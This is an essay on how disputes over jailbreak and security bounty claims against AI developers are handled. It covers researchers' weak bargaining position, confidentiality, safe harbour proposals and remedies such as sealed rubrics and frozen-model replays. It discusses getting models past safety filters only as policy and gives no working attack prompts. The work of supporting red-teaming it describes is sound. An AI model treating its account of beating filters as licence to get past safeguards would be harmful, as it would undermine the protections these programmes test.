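OpenAI changed the reward ranges in its security bounty in November 2026. According to Pogorelec, the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports still awaiting a reward. For bounties awarded in the previous 30 days, it promised to pay the difference if the finding would have earned more under the new ranges.

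The rule for pending reports avoids a dispute. Without it, a researcher who had waited two months for a decision could have received the old rate while someone who reported a similar flaw after the announcement got four times as much. The first researcher would reasonably have blamed OpenAI's slowness for the difference.

Under the 30-day limit, a researcher can still receive more money because OpenAI took longer to decide. Suppose two researchers report equally serious flaws on the same day. OpenAI pays one at the old rate 31 days before it announces the increase, and is still considering the other report when the rates rise. The second researcher gets more. Any cut-off date would cause a problem like this, and a longer period for top-ups would help more people but cost OpenAI more.

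The rule is easy to accept because the rewards went up. If an operator lowered its rewards, applying the new ranges to pending reports would let it save money by delaying decisions. A fair general rule would be to pay the higher of the rates on the submission and decision dates.

OpenAI also introduced larger payments for high-quality reports, explaining that a reliable proof of concept helps engineers isolate a flaw and develop a fix. Like GitHub, OpenAI is trying to make one careful report more profitable than many hasty ones. But the quality multiplier gives researchers another decision to dispute, because a researcher and OpenAI may disagree about how good a report is even when they agree about the flaw.

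OpenAI's engineers now use the company's own models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities. As this improves, OpenAI will probably know about more flaws before outsiders report them. Researchers may then be told more often that OpenAI already knew about a flaw, which would make dated evidence that it knew first more important.

The November changes cover security flaws, so they don't raise the rewards for jailbreaks. But OpenAI could use the same rule for jailbreaks and apply new rewards to pending claims, since this doesn't depend on how anyone judges the attack.

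### What would work for jailbreaks

Complaints about broken promises are the easiest kind for mediators to handle in jailbreak programmes as they do in software ones. A mediator can establish from the report thread, without running the model, that an operator promised an answer in three days and took 30, or that it changed the programme's scope after receiving the report. However, a mediator can hold an operator only to the promises it has made, and the jailbreak programmes make few in public.

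The Fast Payment Commitment would help because it gives the researcher a payment deadline to cite. A month may be too short for an operator that needs several experts to grade ten answers. The operator could still pay a fixed part of the reward once it had confirmed the attack in its logs, and the rest after grading.

Mediators would have more trouble deciding whether a jailbreak worked than whether a software flaw was real. Immunefi forbids testing on live networks, so researchers generally demonstrate flaws on a private copy of the software, and a triager can run the same demonstration. A mediator can't copy Claude or ChatGPT, so the operator would have to provide the right version of the model and its filters, or at least the logs, as well as the rubric for judging the answers. Anthropic's first bounty shows that an operator can share a rubric with a platform's staff.

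An arbitrator could handle some jailbreak disputes well. For example, if a researcher and an operator disagree about how much a prompt may change between questions and still count as universal, the dispute is about what the contract means. LCAM's practice of publishing redacted awards would be especially useful here, because it could show other researchers how "universal" was interpreted without revealing any prompts. But if the researcher and operator disagree about whether an answer would help someone build a weapon, the arbitrator would need a suitable expert, and LCAM's rules would require the researcher to pay that expert if she brought the case.

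An AI system can also change before arbitration ends. Sixty days of mediation and four months of arbitration take about six months. At the higher of the two rates that Chauvin and colleagues measured, the chance that the model or its hardware changes at least once in that time is about 66%. The operator should therefore preserve its records, and if possible a frozen copy of the system, as soon as a dispute begins.

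Vaults would probably make little difference at the largest AI companies. Some cryptocurrency projects may not have the money to pay a large bounty, but OpenAI can afford $50,000. The risk for outside researchers there is that the company decides they haven't earned it. Setting money aside would be more useful at a small start-up, or if somebody outside the company could release it.

Immunefi's permission to publish doesn't suit AI safety bounties well either. It applies only after the operator has fixed the flaw, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a jailbreak has been fully fixed. The same prompt might also work on another company's model. A safer version would let a researcher whose report was rejected publish the operator's reasons and the mediator's recommendation, with the attack removed.

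Immunefi's ban on stealth fixes is worth copying. Under a similar ban, an operator that rejected a researcher's jailbreak but trained its filters on her transcripts would owe her something. She would struggle to prove that the operator had used them, because her prompt might also stop working after an unrelated update. So the operator would have to record which reports it used for training and let a mediator inspect the record.

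## Who holds power in a dispute and proposals to change it

A mediator can inspect an operator's records only if the operator allows it, so a researcher whose claim was rejected needs the cooperation of the company that rejected it. How much she can offer or withhold in return depends mostly on whether she has already submitted her report.

### What she gives up by submitting

The table describes a typical private jailbreak programme.

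| What matters in a dispute | Before she submits | After she submits |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | She can explain it, and the operator has only her attempts in its logs | The operator has her explanation and can often use it without paying |
| Publication | She can publish if no agreement forbids it | She needs permission, even if the operator rejects her report |
| Her reputation | A good record helps her get invitations | A rejection may damage it, and she can't show anyone the report |
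| Model, filters and logs | The operator controls them, but she can run tests | The operator can change or delete them while she waits |
| Rubric and money | The operator controls both | The operator applies the rubric and sets the reward |
| Account access and future invitations | The operator controls both | The operator can withdraw them if she complains |

A researcher's main asset is an attack that the operator doesn't know about, but she may lose that advantage before she reports it. Someone looking for a flaw in downloaded software can often test a private copy, while a jailbreak researcher sends every attempt to the operator's servers. Anthropic lists testing its monitoring systems among its programme's aims, so its staff may notice an attack before the researcher has written it up. Her explanation still saves them the work of finding her successful attempts among a lot of other traffic.

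She also loses the option of selling to someone else. Suppose 0DIN would pay $1,000 for her jailbreak, and she expects the model's developer to pay only $400. If she hasn't signed anything with the developer, she can sell to 0DIN. Once she has joined the developer's confidential programme and reported the attack there, she can't, so she has to choose between $400 and nothing.

Even a researcher who has signed no agreement has few buyers to choose from. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared seven AI developers in July 2025 and listed only Anthropic as having a bounty for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI announced its own that month, but a method for beating one company's filters may be worth little to another company.

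A researcher can also stop taking part. HackerOne's *Misconduct* points out that researchers don't have to work for programmes whose incentives they dislike. Her departure could hurt an operator, since very few people can do the work. Only four entrants passed every level of Anthropic's public contest. But one person leaving quietly has little effect, and others can't follow her if they never hear why she left.

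### How confidentiality weakens her position

Under HackerOne's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, anyone who accepts an invitation to a private programme agrees never to disclose the flaws submitted to it, even if they disagree with a rating.

Rehberger could publish his attack on Claude, and Guan could compare his rewards from three companies, but a researcher in a private jailbreak programme can do neither. She sees only the decision on her own report, while the operator can compare its decisions on all of them. HackerOne can also compare reports across its programmes, but the operators are its customers.

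Confidentiality can stop a researcher from checking whether she is right. HackerOne forbids invited researchers to share details with anyone who hasn't been invited. If the operator says the model she jailbroke gave a wrong answer about chemistry, she can't show the answer to a chemist she knows without first asking for permission.

A researcher may also worry that the operator will suspend her account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper leaves out most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check whether the suspensions were justified. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of a process for appealing suspensions at only three of the seven companies they compared: OpenAI, Inflection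 and Midjourney.

Those findings are more than two years old and cover independent research. An operator is less likely to suspend a researcher for doing what its own bounty invited her to do. Still, a researcher who uses the operator's models for her job could lose much more than a bounty if her relationship with the operator deteriorates.

### Why she can't name her price first

HackerOne could ban a researcher for trying to agree on a price before she hands over her attack, though she might reasonably want to. Its misconduct rules define extortion to include demanding a reward in exchange for details of a flaw and hinting at further flaws that she'll reveal once she is paid.

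An operator could take a researcher's request for a specific bounty as a threat. HackerOne gives the example "I found this bug, and I want $10,000 for it." The researcher might mean only that she thinks $10,000 is fair, but the operator could think she will do something else with the flaw if offered less. HackerOne advises researchers to read the published reward table before reporting and to contact its mediators if the bounty doesn't match.

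That advice works less well for jailbreaks, because a researcher can't tell whether $500 is a mistake when the reward table says only "up to $35,000" at the operator's discretion.

She could also lose legal protection. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, which operators can adopt as their own promise to researchers, lists "withholding findings unless payment is provided" as an example of conduct that may not count as good faith. The US Department of Justice's 2022 policy on charging computer crimes also doesn't treat finding flaws in systems in order to extort the owners as good-faith research. A badly worded email about money isn't necessarily extortion, but a researcher without a lawyer has good reason to avoid sending one.

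These rules protect operators from someone who could demand almost any price for a serious flaw. They also mean the researcher must hand over her work before she knows what it will earn. 0DIN's advance quotes let researchers avoid this problem because the buyer invites the discussion of price and needs only a general description of the attack.

### Why operators want control

Jailbreak bounties can produce dangerous material. In a 2023 report, the research organisation Rethink Priorities worried about leaks of sensitive information and about testers getting extremely harmful output from more capable models. It recommended an annual review of whether public testing was still safe, and it wasn't confident that bounties would remain worthwhile as AI improved. An operator that shares answers with more judges, or lets researchers publish them, increases these risks.

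Operators also have to protect themselves against false and mass-produced claims. HackerOne bans automated submissions because they waste reviewers' time, but even honest entries can take a long time to review. Rethink Priorities describes a 2022 contest in which OpenAI asked the public for examples of problems with ChatGPT. OpenAI received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. At ten minutes per entry, staff would have needed 250 hours to award $10,000 in credits. One researcher felt that none of the entries had taught OpenAI's researchers anything valuable, but mainly blamed the contest's design.

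These are good reasons to keep attacks secret and limit the number of appeals, but they don't justify withholding a decision date or refusing to say whether a report failed on scope or accuracy. Secrecy also has a downside for the public. Rethink Priorities warned that a private bounty could pay people to keep quiet about failures they would otherwise have published.

### What a safe harbour protects

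The best-known proposals to strengthen researchers' position address legal threats and account bans. In a 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who did good-faith research and followed its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise these researchers' accounts, let them appeal if it did, and restore any account it had penalised by mistake.

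A company's promise not to sue is useful to jailbreak researchers because they deliberately get around its restrictions. In the United States, the company might sue them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law against bypassing technical protections. It's unclear how well these laws fit attacks on AI models, but a researcher may not want to pay for the court case that settles it. The promise wouldn't stop a criminal prosecution.

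Longpre and colleagues also argued that a company shouldn't be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. At the time, Anthropic and Meta reserved that decision for themselves. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or non-profits could decide who gets research access, much as the University of Michigan had done for Meta's social media data. A bounty operator that used a similar arrangement for invitations would find it harder to exclude someone for complaining.

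More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the safe harbour proposal in March 2024, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the case to US policymakers, noting that Congress had encouraged protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research. OpenAI had already extended its safe harbour to some academic safety research after seeing a draft of the original paper, though the exact scope of the extension was still unclear.

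HackerOne launched a standard safe harbor for AI research in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026). An operator that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith AI research and to waive terms of service that would restrict it. If somebody else sues the researcher, the operator will help make it known that she acted in good faith. These promises cover only the operator's own systems and research reported to it while the programme is active, so a researcher who doesn't report her finding may not be protected.

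HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for software by default in new programmes, but the AI version is optional. HackerOne agrees with Longpre and colleagues that an operator shouldn't decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. It adds that an operator can't withdraw protection later because of a disagreement.

None of this gives the researcher a right to payment. Suppose the library adopts HackerOne's safe harbour, and she gets its bot to reveal the endings of all ten novels. The library can't sue her for getting past its filter, but it can still decide that three of the endings were too vague and pay her nothing. Even the appeal in the 2024 proposal covers suspended accounts, not rejected claims. A safe harbour might help her indirectly, because she can argue more freely if she doesn't fear a lawsuit or a ban.

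### Reports that reach more than one company

Longpre and others broadened the proposal in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers, and a system for passing reports to every company a flaw might affect. HackerOne lists the paper among the recommendations its AI safe harbour follows.

FLARE-AI, published in 2026, is a working attempt at the reporting part. A researcher answers three yes-or-no questions about the flaw she found, and the system shows her only the relevant fields. She has to complete six fields and can fill in up to 30. She can download the report and send it to several developers, public agencies and flaw databases at once.

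Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In some sessions, security researchers used early versions of the FLARE-AI form to report real flaws they had already found. They pointed out confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, which the team then fixed. The team hasn't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster reviews.

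FLARE-AI could help a researcher by putting copies of her report outside the operator's control. If an agency received the same report on the same day, the operator couldn't easily deny having been told about the flaw. But a participant in a confidential jailbreak programme probably couldn't send those copies without permission. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, which reduces the risk of a leak but means it can't serve as a neutral record. It also has no procedure for grading a jailbreak or settling a dispute over money.

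In their survey, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when another company's model could have the same flaw. A report that an operator wrongly rejects may therefore never reach other developers or the public, which suggests that a copy of each report kept outside the company would be useful.

### No right to a review in the new state laws

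US states have begun to regulate large AI developers, but not how they treat bounty claims. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten state bills in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four had become law by August, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills cover topics such as safety plans and incident reports, and none regulates researchers or gives them a safe harbour.

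Connecticut's law comes closest to helping researchers. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond what the owner authorised, so a test the owner approved isn't a cyberattack. This clarifies the researcher's legal position but doesn't require anyone to review her claim or pay her.

Congress may add federal rules. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that would have outside evaluators, registered with the Department of Commerce, regularly review large developers and their models. The summary mentions whistleblower protection but no right for a bounty hunter to challenge a decision. The draft is one of several competing proposals, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that it was still unclear what form Congress's work on AI would take after the midterm elections.

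The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to the authorities. Because this duty concerns harm, it does little for a researcher whose jailbreak never hurt anyone. Other EU or UK rules might help more.

A researcher can sue for breach of contract, but she would have to show that the operator broke a promise, which is hard when the operator promised to pay only at its sole discretion. Her case would be stronger if she could show that the operator accepted her claim and then failed to pay, or used its discretion dishonestly.

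### Six ways to make disputes fairer

Operators could change most of this without waiting for a new law. The table compares six remedies.

| Remedy | What it would help settle | Main cost | Main weakness | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision deadline | Complaints about delay | Enough reviewers to meet it | May lead to hasty rejections | On software platforms, and as a target at 0DIN |
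| Written reasons | Which point the two sides disagree about | Reviewers' time | Detailed reasons can reveal the answer key | Immunefi requires them |
| Joint replay on a frozen model | Whether and how often the attack works | Keeping old systems usable | Doesn't show whether an answer is harmful | No known AI bounty offers it, though some hosts keep old models |
| Rubric fixed by a cryptographic commitment | Whether the operator changed its standard | Very little | A bad rubric stays bad | Only proposed for AI bounties |
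| Cleared outside judge | Harm, scope and partial success | Expert fees and security checks | Few people have the expertise | In some contests, but not publicly offered by the main jailbreak bounties |
| Reward money held by a third party | Refusal or failure to pay | Money the operator can't use | Little help if the operator still picks the winners | In a limited form for cryptocurrency projects |

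Grading deadlines can be hard to meet when many reports arrive. If two experts each spend five minutes on each of ten answers, a report takes 100 minutes of expert time to grade. A team with 80 hours of expert time a week can grade 48 such reports. If 150 arrive in a week, the team has only 32 minutes for each, so it must either miss the deadline or grade carelessly.

The rules also need to cover what happens when the operator misses a deadline. A small fixed payment, limited to reports whose transcripts match the operator's logs, would be safer than paying every overdue claim in full. With full payment, people could profit by flooding the operator with junk reports until it missed its deadlines. Alternatively, a missed deadline could give the researcher the right to an outside review.

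Written reasons can be short. A researcher learns much more from "Answers three and seven were inaccurate" than from the label "informative," and the sentence reveals little about the correct answers. The operator may have to refuse to explain what was wrong with answer seven, because a correction could itself be dangerous, but the researcher would at least know that she needs an expert in the subject rather than another argument about scope.

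#### Replaying the attack together

Longpre and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers often need continued access to a model that doesn't change. Anthropic's bounty instead gives participants access to its newest system, which suits testing current safeguards but not settling an old claim.

For a joint replay, the operator would save the model, filters and settings when the report arrived. The two sides would agree on the number of attempts and the pass mark, then watch the same runs. The operator could shut down the old system between replays, as long as it could load it again on a private machine.

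Many disputes wouldn't need a replay, because people can more easily check the server logs to see whether an attack worked once. A replay is more useful when the rules require an attack to work "reliably", since somebody then has to measure how often it succeeds.

#### Sealing the rubric

A published hash, or short code computed from the secret rubric, would let an auditor check later that nobody had changed it. To make a full cryptographic commitment, the operator joins the rubric, r, to a long random number, s, and publishes the code

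c = H(r ‖ s)

where ‖ means "joined to" and H is the hash function. In a dispute, the operator shows r and s to the auditor, who repeats the calculation and compares the result with c. A match is strong proof, because finding a different rubric that gives the same code is practically impossible.

The random number s stops people from guessing the secret. If the operator committed to a pass mark between one and ten without s, anyone could compute the codes for all ten numbers and see which one matched.

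The operator should commit to the rubric for each question separately, so that it can show an auditor one rubric without revealing the other nine. The commitment should also cover the pass mark, the grader's instructions and the version of any model that does the grading. Otherwise the operator could keep the rubric the same and make the grader stricter.

The same method would help with claims that the operator already knew about a flaw. Whenever its staff found a jailbreak, they could publish a commitment to their internal report. If Anthropic had done this before Paul reported his attack on Claude, an auditor could have confirmed that the company had found it first. The auditor would still need to check that the internal report was specific, because an operator that wrote "role-play attacks may work" shouldn't be able to reject every role-play jailbreak as already known.

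#### Bringing in a judge

An outside judge could settle disputes that logs and sealed rubrics cannot, such as whether an answer would really help someone build a weapon. Human judges from the UK AI Security Institute reviewed appeals in Gray Swan's 2025 contest, and volunteers at DEF CON helped entrants make their case. For a biology bounty, the judge would need expert knowledge and permission to see dangerous material. Few people have both, and some of them may work for AI companies or hope to.

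At $200 an hour, the 100 minutes of expert grading in the example above would cost about $330, or 1% of a $35,000 reward. Finding and clearing the experts would probably cost more.

Deciding who pays is harder. Suppose the researcher pays a fee to appeal and gets it back if she wins. With a 10% chance of winning $35,000, the appeal is worth making unless the fee is more than about $3,900:

0.1 × $35,000 ÷ 0.9 ≈ $3,900

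A fee high enough to discourage weak appeals would also shut out people with strong cases and little money. It would be fairer for the operator to pay for appeals and limit them to one per report, or to reports that came close to passing.

The registered evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill might eventually be suitable judges of these disputes, since they would already have experience reviewing AI companies. The bill wouldn't give them this job, so operators would have to hire them for it.

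#### Taking the money out of the operator's hands

At a large AI company, setting reward money aside would help researchers mainly if the operator couldn't get it back. Suppose an operator pays $500,000 a year into a fund for jailbreak rewards, and anything left over goes towards the next year's rewards. Rejecting a valid claim would save the operator nothing that year. The operator might still reject one to make its safeguards look stronger, so an outside judge would have to decide when to release the money.

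Rethink Priorities preferred that an independent organisation or a government, not the operator, define the dangerous behaviour and reward people who exposed it. Under its proposal, prizes would be up to $1 million, and the organiser would publish every submission it considered safe to release. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that a trial would take four months and cost up to $500,000.

0DIN already resembles this in some ways, but as the buyer it isn't an independent judge either.
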